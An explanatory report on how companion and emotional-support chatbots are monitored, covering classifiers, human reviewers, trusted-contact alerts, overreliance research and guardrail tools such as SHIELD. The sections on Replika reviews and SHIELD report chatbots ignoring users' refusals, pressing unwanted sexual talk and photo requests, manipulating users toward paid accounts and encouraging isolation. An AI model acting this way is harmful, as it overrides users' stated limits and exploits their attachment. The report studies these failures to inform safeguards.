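# Human Review and Automated Guardrails in Companion and Emotional Support Chatbots, and the User's Right to Choose

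## Companion chatbots and the layers that watch over them

A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used for a continuing emotional relationship with its user. People tell these systems about loneliness, grief, sex, quarrels at home and sometimes thoughts of suicide. Several companies that run them now scan the conversations for signs of danger. Software does most of the scanning and passes some conversations to human reviewers, who at some companies can alert a parent, a friend or the police. This monitoring raises technical questions about how well it works, as well as the question of what a company may do to an adult who wanted to talk and did not ask for help.

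### Apps, therapy tools and general assistants

Companion apps such as Character.AI, Chai and Nomi give users a character they can return to. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) distinguishes these apps, which have a persistent personality and remember earlier conversations, from general assistants, where the session ends once the user gets an answer. Companies market companion apps as sources of friendship, romance and emotional support and as a remedy for loneliness, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

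A purpose-built mental health chatbot has the narrower job of taking users through exercises from an established treatment, most often cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and behaviour. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 of these chatbots from 11 countries. Developers had usually trained the underlying model further on material such as counselling dialogues, or written detailed instructions for it, and clinicians or other specialists had helped design most of the chatbots. Few had got beyond early trials. Five of the studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so those five offer little evidence about the users at greatest risk.

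General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle tasks ranging from computer code to recipes. Their makers did not design them as therapists, and any relationship comes from how people use them. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, notes that people sometimes form a relationship with an assistant without meaning to, after using it for work.

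More intimate chatbots do not necessarily have more trust and safety staff. eSafety asked four companion services how many people worked on trust and safety on September 30, 2025. Character.AI reported 37, of whom 16 were moderators. Chai reported 6.5, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on this work. Nomi, which had seven staff in total, and Chub AI, which has since withdrawn from Australia, had nobody dedicated to it.

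Mental health chatbots do not reliably have more human oversight than companion chatbots. In the Therabot trial, clinicians supervised every reply and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. Moderators for two other chatbots, Clare R and Emohaa, monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content. Most of the remaining studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could supervise every reply outside a trial, given the volume of conversation.

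### How many people use chatbots for support

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship, and 42% to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts the share of adults who do not use chatbots at 51%, so about one in five chatbot users turns to them for emotional support or advice. Emotional support use is more common among young adults, at one in five of all adults under 30, including those who do not use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

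Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May 2026, gives a much larger number, classifying 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". Most of the gap comes from its definition, which includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose was entertainment, at 66% of the group, while 32% had discussed their feelings, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. This means about 9% of all US adult internet users discuss their feelings with a chatbot and about 5% turn to one when lonely, which is close to what Pew Research Center found.

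In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, which suggests that much of the confiding happens on general assistants. But Bengio and colleagues report that some dedicated companion apps have tens of millions of active users, though in a survey of 404 regular users, fun and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing to use them. A 2026 eSafety survey of Australian children aged 10 to 17 found that 8% had ever used a companion app, while 79% had used either a companion or an assistant.

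People often confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody to act on what they write. In the Elon University survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private. One respondent described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Another told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but not a therapist, for fear of being forced into inpatient treatment. Monitoring may protect such users, but it also removes part of their reason for confiding in a chatbot.

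### The four layers

A service can protect users from harm with four layers: the model's own training, automated checks on messages and replies, a human reviewer, and a person outside the company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described all four in documents it published in 2026, and its system is the main example here.

Developers can train a model to respond to the text of a conversation by refusing a request, calming the exchange or offering a helpline number, but training alone does not bring another person in. A request that looks ordinary by itself can also mean something different after an hour of talk about despair. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries" for cases where the warning signs appeared in an earlier conversation. A separate model writes these short factual notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when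 there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the danger was to others. The company built the tests around difficult cases and gave no starting rates, so readers cannot tell from these gains how often the model still fails.

Guardrails are automated checks that run alongside the model. They examine messages or replies and can change, block or redirect the conversation. Many guardrails are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "self-harm" and "no concern". OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. One assistant in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues bypassed ChatGPT when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm, and gave prewritten replies that pointed to crisis lines.

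Guardrail coverage varies by service. During the period eSafety examined, Chai did not check the output of all its relevant models, and Nomi and Chub AI had gaps in checking both users' messages and the chatbots' replies. A guardrail can also raise a flag, which is an automated signal that a conversation may need attention, not a finding that it does.

Human review means that a trained person reads flagged material, or contacts the user, before or after the system acts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag as low risk, have the account shut if the user has broken the rules on violence, or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI employs them because software may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing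 the user's intent. Escalation means taking a more intrusive step, such as passing the case to a reviewer, a clinician, a relative or the police.

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name a trusted contact, a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a small team reviews every case before a notice goes out and aims to do so in under an hour. A sample notice in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives the user's name and the fact that they discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, but includes no transcript. Although the contact knows the least about the conversation, they may be able to do the most to help because they can telephone, visit or call the emergency services. For a teenager with a linked account, the notice goes to a parent.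 OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Bengio and colleagues use "defence-in-depth" to mean combining several safeguards, since none is perfectly reliable. However, the layers do not back each other up equally. In the trusted contact system, a reviewer reads only the conversations that software has flagged, so the reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but cannot catch a conversation the software missed. The contact hears only about conversations that a reviewer has judged serious.

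Some services lack whole layers. In the period eSafety covered, Chub AI did not detect messages about self-harm, and Chai and Nomi did not refer users to help when they detected one. Chai has since told the regulator that it redirects messages linked to certain harms.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Acute risk means signs of imminent danger to life, such as a stated plan for suicide. Suppose 20 of 10,000 conversations contain it and a classifier checks all 10,000. The counts below are invented.

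| | Acute risk present | Acute risk absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,780 | 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe conversations that it leaves alone, here 9,780 of 9,980, or 98%. A false positive is a case the system flags although the danger it looks for is absent, and there are 200 of them. Both percentages look respectable, and still most of the flags are wrong, because the danger is rare. (The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value.)

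A developer can usually make a filter catch more harmful content by accepting more false positives. Clare R's makers deliberately chose a filter that over-flags potentially harmful content, and people review the results. This is sensible if a false positive takes a moderator two minutes to review, but less so if the flag interrupts the user or locks them out of the app. Clare R also blocked further use when it detected a safety concern.

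### Three cases

The following cases are invented. Each puts a different strain on the layers.

In Case A, a user tells a chatbot that they are going to kill themselves on the coming Friday and describes a plan. This is acute risk, and every layer can help. The model can urge the user to seek help, a guardrail can display a crisis line and raise a flag, a reviewer can confirm that the threat looks real, and a trusted contact can call if the user has named one. Few people would object to some response. The case becomes difficult if the user has named nobody and refuses help, or would never have written the message had they known a stranger might read it.

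In Case B, a user writes a dark role-play about death. The chatbot plays a ghost, and the user plays a character who wants to join it and has chosen the night to do so. The individual messages may be nearly identical to those in Case A, and a classifier that checks them one at a time may well flag them. If the writer is in no danger, the flag is a false positive, and a crisis message has needlessly interrupted the story. The writer may have chosen a chatbot to avoid that kind of reaction. One respondent to Elon University asked AI questions that they would never ask people, because people would take them seriously and think them dangerous. But a person can also use a character to voice something they cannot say in their own name, so the fictional frame alone does not show whether the user is in danger. A reviewer would want to know what the user wrote before and after the story.

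In Case C, a widowed adult talks to a companion every night, calls it the best part of the day and no longer returns friends' calls. No single message contains a threat. ChatGPT's safety summaries would not help, because OpenAI limits that work to self-harm and harm to others. The nearest measure it describes is a suggestion to take a break after extended use. The person's behavior may be emotional overreliance or a bereaved person's reasonable choice of company. In the Elon University survey, 11% of companion users would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, and one user who was isolated by ill health relied on it for social needs. To measure a detector for Case C, a developer would first have to decide which column of the table above this person belongs in.

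The user in Case A might well agree with a reviewer that something is wrong. The user in Case C may deny it, and knows far more than any reviewer about their marriage, their friends and how they spent their evenings before they used the chatbot. These cases raise the questions of who should decide that something is wrong and what they may then do about it.

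## Telling a user's preference from harm

A company that runs a companion chatbot can see what its users do and ask them what they like, but neither reveals what they would want on reflection or whether the chatbot is good for them. These four things are easy to confuse in Case C, where a widowed adult talks to the companion every night and calls it the best part of the day. Their considered preference is what they would want after thinking it over with the relevant information, which might include how often they used to see their friends. Even then, people can be wrong about whether something leaves them better off.

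### Doing, liking and wanting on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) separates ordinary desires from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to concentrate on one's work (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). Frankfurt's best-known character is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the wish to abstain to win. If the craving wins, the addict can say that it moved them against their own will (quoted in Pomona College course notes). A "wanton" addict has the same conflict but does not care which desire wins. A willing addict has the craving and is content to act on it (Oxford University Press student materials).

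Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each spend two hours a night with the same chatbot. Ana wishes every night that she had gone to bed instead. Ben has never thought about it. Carla has thought about it and considers the time well spent. The app's records look the same for all three. Cutting Ana off after an hour might help her do what she wants, but the company would need another reason to cut Carla off, such as damage to her health. Even Carla's approval is not a considered preference if she lacks relevant information, such as the fact that the company could change the character's personality overnight.

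Ratings have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the assistant Claude, looked for exchanges that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment at a higher rate than the baseline. The study suggests that approval in the moment may be a poor guide to what people want, or that people may have a robust desire to defer, but thumbs-up ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

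### Why time in the app cannot settle the matter

Platforms have far more data on how long people use them than on how satisfied those people are. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why data on time spent can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. In its opening example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who decides that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may be making things worse for someone who was hoping to stop, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

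Their mathematical model describes people going through posts or videos. Each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the authors treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item there is a probability *p* that the person carries on by impulse. The authors call *p* "moreishness". Only when impulse does not take over can the person decide whether to stop. There is also a probability *q*, after each item, that the person still wants more on reflection. An item the person wants is worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net benefit to the person, *S*, are then:

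*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Here 1/(1 − *q*) is the number of items the person wanted, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number they went through on impulse after having had enough. If *S* would be negative, they do not open the app.

To apply this to chatbots, we can treat each exchange of messages as an item and use invented values of 2 for *v* and 1 for *W*.

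| | Chatbot X (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | Chatbot Y (*q* = 5/6, *p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the user wanted | 10 | 6 |
| Exchanges on impulse | 0 | 4 |
| Session length | 10 | 10 |
| Net benefit | 10 | 2 |

A company that measured only session length would see no difference between X and Y, although the user gets five times as much out of X. A rule that flagged conversations after ten exchanges would treat both users alike.

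The model also explains why a company may see engagement climb steadily and then see some of its keenest users delete their accounts. If designers make an app more moreish and change nothing else, sessions get longer while the benefit to the user shrinks. When the benefit reaches zero, the user quits.

The model has limits as a guide to companion chatbots. It assumes that each item is independent of the last, whereas a companion remembers earlier conversations and adapts to them. It also leaves out that past use can change what a person enjoys later, which is one feature of addiction. Siding with the reflective self is also an assumption, since someone might reasonably think that they plan too much and are happiest when they give in.

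### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

Researchers can look for signs of trouble in what people write, instead of measuring time. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a Taxonomy of Relational Risks for this purpose, which separately lists 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance and 35 relational harms.

Emotional reliance can be defined as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and regulation. Under this definition, reliance is not a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Overreliance is easier to define when people use AI to make decisions, because accepting a wrong answer means they relied on it too much. There is no correct amount of comfort to take from a chatbot, so emotional overreliance is defined by the character of the reliance.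 Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the chatbot. Overreliance and relational harm can each occur without the other.

The behaviours come from 44 published papers. The table shows how many of the 114 conversations in the study contained each one.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treats the AI as a friend or partner, or as having experiences | 58 |
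| Sharing private life | Discloses personally meaningful matters | 35 |
| Parasocial trust | Treats the AI's advice or judgement as credible personal guidance | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on the AI for comfort, relief or closeness | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Lets the AI interpret their feelings or make weighty personal judgements | 13 |
| Emotional contagion | Shows a mood that the AI's words have visibly shaped | 9 |
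| Role adherence distress | Gets upset when the AI steps out of its expected role | 8 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by the AI's behaviour | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Calls the AI uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 |
| No need to talk to others | Reports less desire for human company | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Says the AI fills a gap in human connection | 4 |
| Identity integration | Describes the AI as part of who they are | 3 |
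| Attachment distress | Fears losing the AI, or grieves over changes to it | 2 |
| Compulsive return | Keeps going back despite trying to stop | 1 |

The 35 harms come from 69 papers on relationships among people and between people and AI. Twenty harms, such as distress, loss of autonomy and undermined confidence, affect the individual. Ten affect a particular relationship, with the chatbot or with another person. The other five, such as isolation and divorce, affect the user's wider social life.

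Coders could record a harm only if they could link it to the AI, either because the chatbot caused or worsened it or because it came from an event in the relationship or the user's reliance. Trouble that a user merely described to the chatbot did not count, since otherwise almost anyone who turned to a chatbot in a crisis would appear to have been harmed by it. One man told a chatbot that his wife had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking for his name. His distress at that reply was a relational harm, but his grief about his marriage alone would not have been.

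The study also excluded conversations that were entirely role-play, because a character's words may not express the writer's state of mind. This left 114 of 155 conversations, from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Five of the paper's authors, from computer science and communication, served as coders. Three to five of them read each conversation independently and labeled each message in light of those around it. They then reviewed one another's labels and kept those that a majority supported. Before this review, their median agreement was 0.76 across the 36 labels for which it could be calculated, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their agreement shows that they applied the definitions consistently, but the users might have described their own conversations differently.

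### What the conversations showed

The coders found at least one reliance behaviour in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm in 12 (10.5%). So at least 60 of the 72 conversations with reliance behaviours contained no observable harm.

The 63.2% figure does not measure how many users rely on chatbots too much. Most of these conversations qualified at least partly because the user treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is how companion apps are advertised to be used. Feeling less alone also counts, though many users would call it the benefit they came for. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, and they look for behaviours that recur and combine. By that standard, the problem may be limited to a few users. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any reliance behaviour, and five conversations contained about 61% of those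 messages.

Observable harm is also less clear-cut than it sounds. The most common harm was "negative emotions", with 37 of 117 instances. One user felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests. Another, who found a chatbot comforting, said they had not known how lonely they were. A good friend can prompt either feeling. Another user felt guilty about not spending enough time with her chatbot, and had earlier told it that it had helped keep her alive. The taxonomy has 35 labels for harm and none for benefit, so it cannot show whether she was better or worse off overall.

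The two lists also overlap. "Emotional dependence" is a reliance behaviour, but the harms include "dependency" and "attachment", which refer to excessive reliance or a bond that brings distress or other bad consequences. Dependency was the second most common harm, with 19 instances. It often appeared alongside emotional dependence, but the two labels describe much the same thing, so the pairing is weak evidence that reliance leads to harm.

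Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether software could detect the 14 behaviours. They gave three open-weight language models, Gemma, Kimi and GLM, a definition of each behaviour and up to five messages on either side of the one being checked. The test sets contained four messages without the behaviour for every message with it. To make the task harder, half of the messages without it showed some other reliance behaviour. They scored detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. A detector passed if it scored at least 0.70 and also did well on messages without the behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt passed.

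Results would probably be worse in a live service. The reported scores are the best for each behaviour from many combinations tried on the same data. The detectors could also read what came after a message, which a system that has to respond at once cannot do. The behaviours are also much rarer in practice than in the test, which had one positive example for every four negatives. The best detector for "genuine companion" was right in about 63% of its flags. That behaviour appeared in about 3.6% of users' messages, and if the detector's false alarm rate stayed the same, only about one flag in five would be right. The real figure could be better, since the test included so many difficult examples, but the paper warns against reading its scores as precision in real use.

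No detector found the study's one example of compulsive return or any of its five examples of having no need to talk to others. The sample is small, but being unable to stop and giving up on other people are close to what most people mean by overreliance.

### What donated conversations leave out

The conversations came from English-speaking adults who had agreed to donate them, and who may differ from people who would never let a researcher see their chats. Among the 63 users whose files had usable dates, half had histories that spanned about two and a half hours or less. Histories that short show little of how a relationship develops, and a coder could hardly have seen compulsive return in them.

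A snapshot cannot show whether a chatbot made a lonely person lonelier or loneliness led them to confide in it. Coders saw only the text, so they could not know that someone had stopped seeing friends unless that person mentioned it, and the 10.5% excludes any harm that users did not write about. The study also did not compare these users with similar people who had no chatbot.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more socially engaged with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those with stronger engagement at follow-up reported lower wellbeing. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human contact, but the links were small. The researchers also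 measured engagement, contact and wellbeing at the same follow-up, so people may instead have turned to the chatbot because they were already losing contact with others. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not take part in the second survey.

### What randomised trials add

Random assignment helps separate a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who choose to use it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those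 who could talk about anything, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People in the voice groups were somewhat less lonely and dependent than those using text, though this advantage faded with heavier use.

In the trial's most striking result, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is weaker evidence than the results on topic and mode of conversation, which the researchers assigned. Participants chose how long to stay beyond the minimum, so, as with a survey, it is unclear whether longer use caused these outcomes. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but without a group that used no chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out causes such as holidays or the season.

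*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to distinguishing liking from wanting. The researchers adjusted an open-weight model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in building a bond, while the coldest was formal and avoided bonding. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, which measured liking. The researchers measured wanting by separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

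Participants' liking and wanting diverged over the month. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Separation distress rose, more quickly with the relationship-seeking versions, which also made people more eager to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did.

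The study compared how liking and wanting changed in each participant. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%, while 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the paper interprets as a sign that dependency may be forming. Relationship-seeking led to this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 exposed to it instead of the colder versions. When people also had emotional conversations, it was one extra person for every 11.

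Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of craving. People also feel sad when they part from friends, and the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues accept that in healthy human relationships, too, excitement fades while attachment deepens. They find the pattern worrying because participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell at the same time. That is a reasonable argument about the average, but it does not show that 23.0% of the sample had a disorder.

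The month of relationship-seeking chat neither measurably improved nor measurably harmed people's wellbeing. They felt a little better straight after a conversation, but this effect weakened over time. Those assigned to emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). A service that surveyed users after their first session would have concluded that warmth was a clear success.

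Other experiments have found benefits, at least in the short term. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without it. The results depend heavily on what the companion is compared with. Using one may be better than spending the evening alone and worse than talking to a friend, but some users would not otherwise be talking to a friend.

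Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not measurably change. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the results may not apply to people who use a companion chatbot for comfort. The study is evidence against using daily time on a chatbot as a measure of harm, because people who had used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had held an account for longer did.

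### Testing Cases B and C

No single measurement will separate preference from harm, but a service can combine several imperfect ones. It can ask the user, ask again later, check whether the user has lost activities or contacts, and compare what is happening with goals the user has set. The service learns something different from each of these about the writer in Case B and the widowed adult in Case C.

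Case B, the dark role-play about a ghost, is mainly a factual question of whether the writer is in danger. If they are not, what they want does not conflict with what is good for them. The most useful test is to ask the writer, outside the story, whether any of it is about them. Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy would not help if the whole conversation stayed in character, because they excluded such conversations. Asking again the next day could show whether the writing left the person calmer or more distressed, but that would be too late if the character's chosen night is tonight. Giving up other activities is a weak sign here, because a writer may keep up with work and friends whether or not they are in danger. The writer's goal is more informative. If they set out to write a ghost story and are writing one, the chatbot is doing what they wanted, but if they say they are using the character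 to say goodbye, they may be in danger.

The person in Case C already calls the companion the best part of the day, so their answer today would be clear, but it might differ next month. They should also be asked whether they want more conversations, fewer or the same number, rather than whether they enjoy them. Someone who says "fewer" and keeps coming back resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing it with the time they do spend. The user of Chatbot Y would ask for six exchanges and have ten. Session length alone would not show that they wanted fewer. Closing the gap should not become the goal, though, because a person who never opens the app has no gap either.

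A voluntary break would reveal more because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it makes little difference to people who still want to be there but gives those who stayed on impulse a chance to leave. For a bereaved person, though, the break may itself cause distress. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems when it faced closure. Missing the companion would show only that it matters to the person, which was already clear.

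The unanswered calls are the most worrying fact in Case C. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of Reddit posts likely to be by teenagers, describes an approach that separates frequent from problematic use by looking for bad consequences, loss of control and the displacement of activities the person values. If the friends were mostly the late spouse's and the calls were a chore, the person has lost little that they valued. If the person stopped answering after the funeral and found the chatbot months later, the chatbot did not cause the withdrawal, though it may be making it easier to continue. A system with access only to the conversation would probably lack this information unless the user mentioned it.

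The user's own goals are the fairest standard because they don't depend on anyone else's view of how the user should spend their time. Suppose a user told the companion in January that they wanted to be seeing friends again by summer, and by July they have seen nobody. Reminding them of that goal would be hard to call an imposition. If they never had such a goal, or have thought about it and dropped it, they look more like Frankfurt's willing addict, who endorses his own addiction, and any case for concern has to be based on their welfare.

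But goals can change through use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's desire for AI companionship, while one conversation had no detectable effect a month later. So when the person in Case C says in July that they no longer want to see friends, the companion may have helped form that preference. The preference may still be genuine, since marriages and friendships also change what people want. But the companion's possible influence is a reason to record early on what users want, and to ask later what changed their minds.

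### Whose idea of intimacy?

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their own list of warning signs, like any other, is open to the objection that it turns a particular view of intimacy into a measurement. Calling a pattern overreliance can assume that there is a right way to seek support, manage emotions and divide affection between humans and AI. They think the problem is most serious for people with few other places to turn. For example, "No need to talk to others" would be a strange warning sign for someone like the housebound respondent to the Elon University survey, who may have few others to talk to.

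The paper responds that the taxonomy identifies patterns that may deserve a closer look in context, and does not decide which kinds of intimacy with an AI are acceptable. The paper separates behaviours from harms so that affection or trust alone does not count as damage. It also argues that users and relevant experts should help decide when a service steps in, and that more intrusive steps should require stronger evidence. Prompting the user to reflect would require less evidence than restricting access or telling a third party, and the paper rejects automated detection alone as a basis for high-stakes intervention.

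This answers part of the objection. If a user is distressed because a chatbot ignored what they said, a coder can record the harm without a theory of what intimacy should be. But dependency counts as a harm when reliance is "excessive" or "inappropriate", and a coder needs some standard of acceptable reliance to apply those words. Many of the behaviours would also seem normal in a marriage, where people call each other irreplaceable, defer to each other's judgement and fear being parted. Chatbots may deserve more suspicion, because a company can alter or withdraw them and may profit from the attachment. That is a reason to watch the company's conduct as well as the user's feelings, but it does not show that the widowed adult in Case C has chosen badly. Whether a service could interfere even if they had is a separate question.

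## Automated guardrails: what they detect and how

Developers build guardrails to detect three kinds of problems: acute risk in what the user writes, harmful conduct by the chatbot, and patterns that develop slowly over many sessions. Software can often look for acute risk using only the user's messages. To detect harmful conduct it has to check the chatbot's replies, and to detect slow patterns it needs a record of weeks or months. The published tools described here concentrate on acute risk and harmful conduct, and their tests cover no more than a single conversation.

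### What a single message leaves out

Researchers analysed more than 35,000 Google Play Store reviews of the companion app Replika and found over 800 that mentioned harassment or other unwanted behaviour, according to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* Of these, 22% said the chatbot persistently disregarded limits the user had set, such as by repeating unwanted sexual conversations, 13% described unwanted requests to exchange photos, and 11% felt that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them into paying for a premium account. The behaviour continued after users wrote "no" or "please stop", and it occurred whether they had set the relationship to sibling, mentor or romantic partner. The 800 reviews are a little over 2% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how many users had such an experience, because people choose whether to write a review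 and what to put in it.

A filter for sexual content would be a poor remedy because some users want a sexual relationship with a companion, and the same sentence can be welcome to one person and harassment to another. To tell these cases apart, a guardrail would need the relationship setting and a record of whether the user had already said no.

Patterns that develop slowly are even harder to detect. In Case C, the widowed adult might write one evening that they would rather stay in and talk than go out. A classifier that checks only that message would find nothing that justifies a flag. But it might matter that they have written something similar on sixty evenings and have stopped mentioning their friends. Making the classifier more sensitive would not solve the problem, because it would then flag everyone who wanted a quiet night. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that services respond to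 recurring patterns instead of isolated signals.

### A classifier on each message

The simplest design runs every user message through a classifier. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested one made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. It uses a large language model with detailed instructions to sort messages into crisis and no crisis, then assign each crisis to categories such as suicide, psychosis, abuse or substance misuse. The study tested only these labels. A service would still have to decide whether a flag should bring up a helpline number, alert a reviewer or do something else.

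The team used language models to write 1,800 test messages, half of them crises, and two clinicians labelled them. The filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. On 794 human-written messages from a dataset published by NVIDIA, it caught 98.2% of crises but wrongly flagged about one safe message in seven.

That difference probably arose largely because the first test was easy. About 91% of Verily's crisis messages stated the danger outright, while the safe ones were about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results. People write to companion chatbots about grief, loneliness and anger, so their safe messages look much more like their dangerous ones.

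The choice of test mattered even more for OpenAI's general moderation tool, which caught 41.9% of the crises in Verily's messages and 88.2% of those in NVIDIA's. This is partly because Verily counted several kinds of crisis that the tool does not cover. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters would raise too many false alarms to run without people checking the alerts.

### A second model that supervises the chatbot

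Another design uses a second language model to supervise the first. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, which takes the user's message and the chatbot's reply as input. Its instructions describe five concerns: emotional over-attachment, violations of consent and boundaries, role-play of abuse or crime, manipulation to prolong the conversation, and encouragement of isolation. If the supervising model finds none of these, it does nothing. Otherwise it writes a warning that the user sees alongside the unchanged reply.

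To test SHIELD, the researchers used language models to write 100 prompts, including some intended to provoke bad replies, and gave each one to five chatbots. One of the senior authors, with experience as a psychotherapist, judged the exchanges. Three of the 500 exchanges are missing from the table because of technical failures.

| | Concerning reply | Appropriate reply |
|---|---|---|
| SHIELD gave a warning | 38 | 22 |
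| SHIELD gave no warning | 26 | 411 |

The paper reports that SHIELD reduced concerning content by 50% to 79%, but the calculation counts every concerning reply that drew a warning as removed. SHIELD flagged 38 of 64 concerning replies, so the overall "reduction" of 59% is its sensitivity. The low and high figures come from GPT-4.1, where SHIELD flagged 8 of 16 concerning replies, and Gemma 3 1B, where it flagged 11 of 14. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Gemma's replies also drew more than half of the false alarms. The study did not measure whether a warning beside a manipulative message makes the message less harmful.

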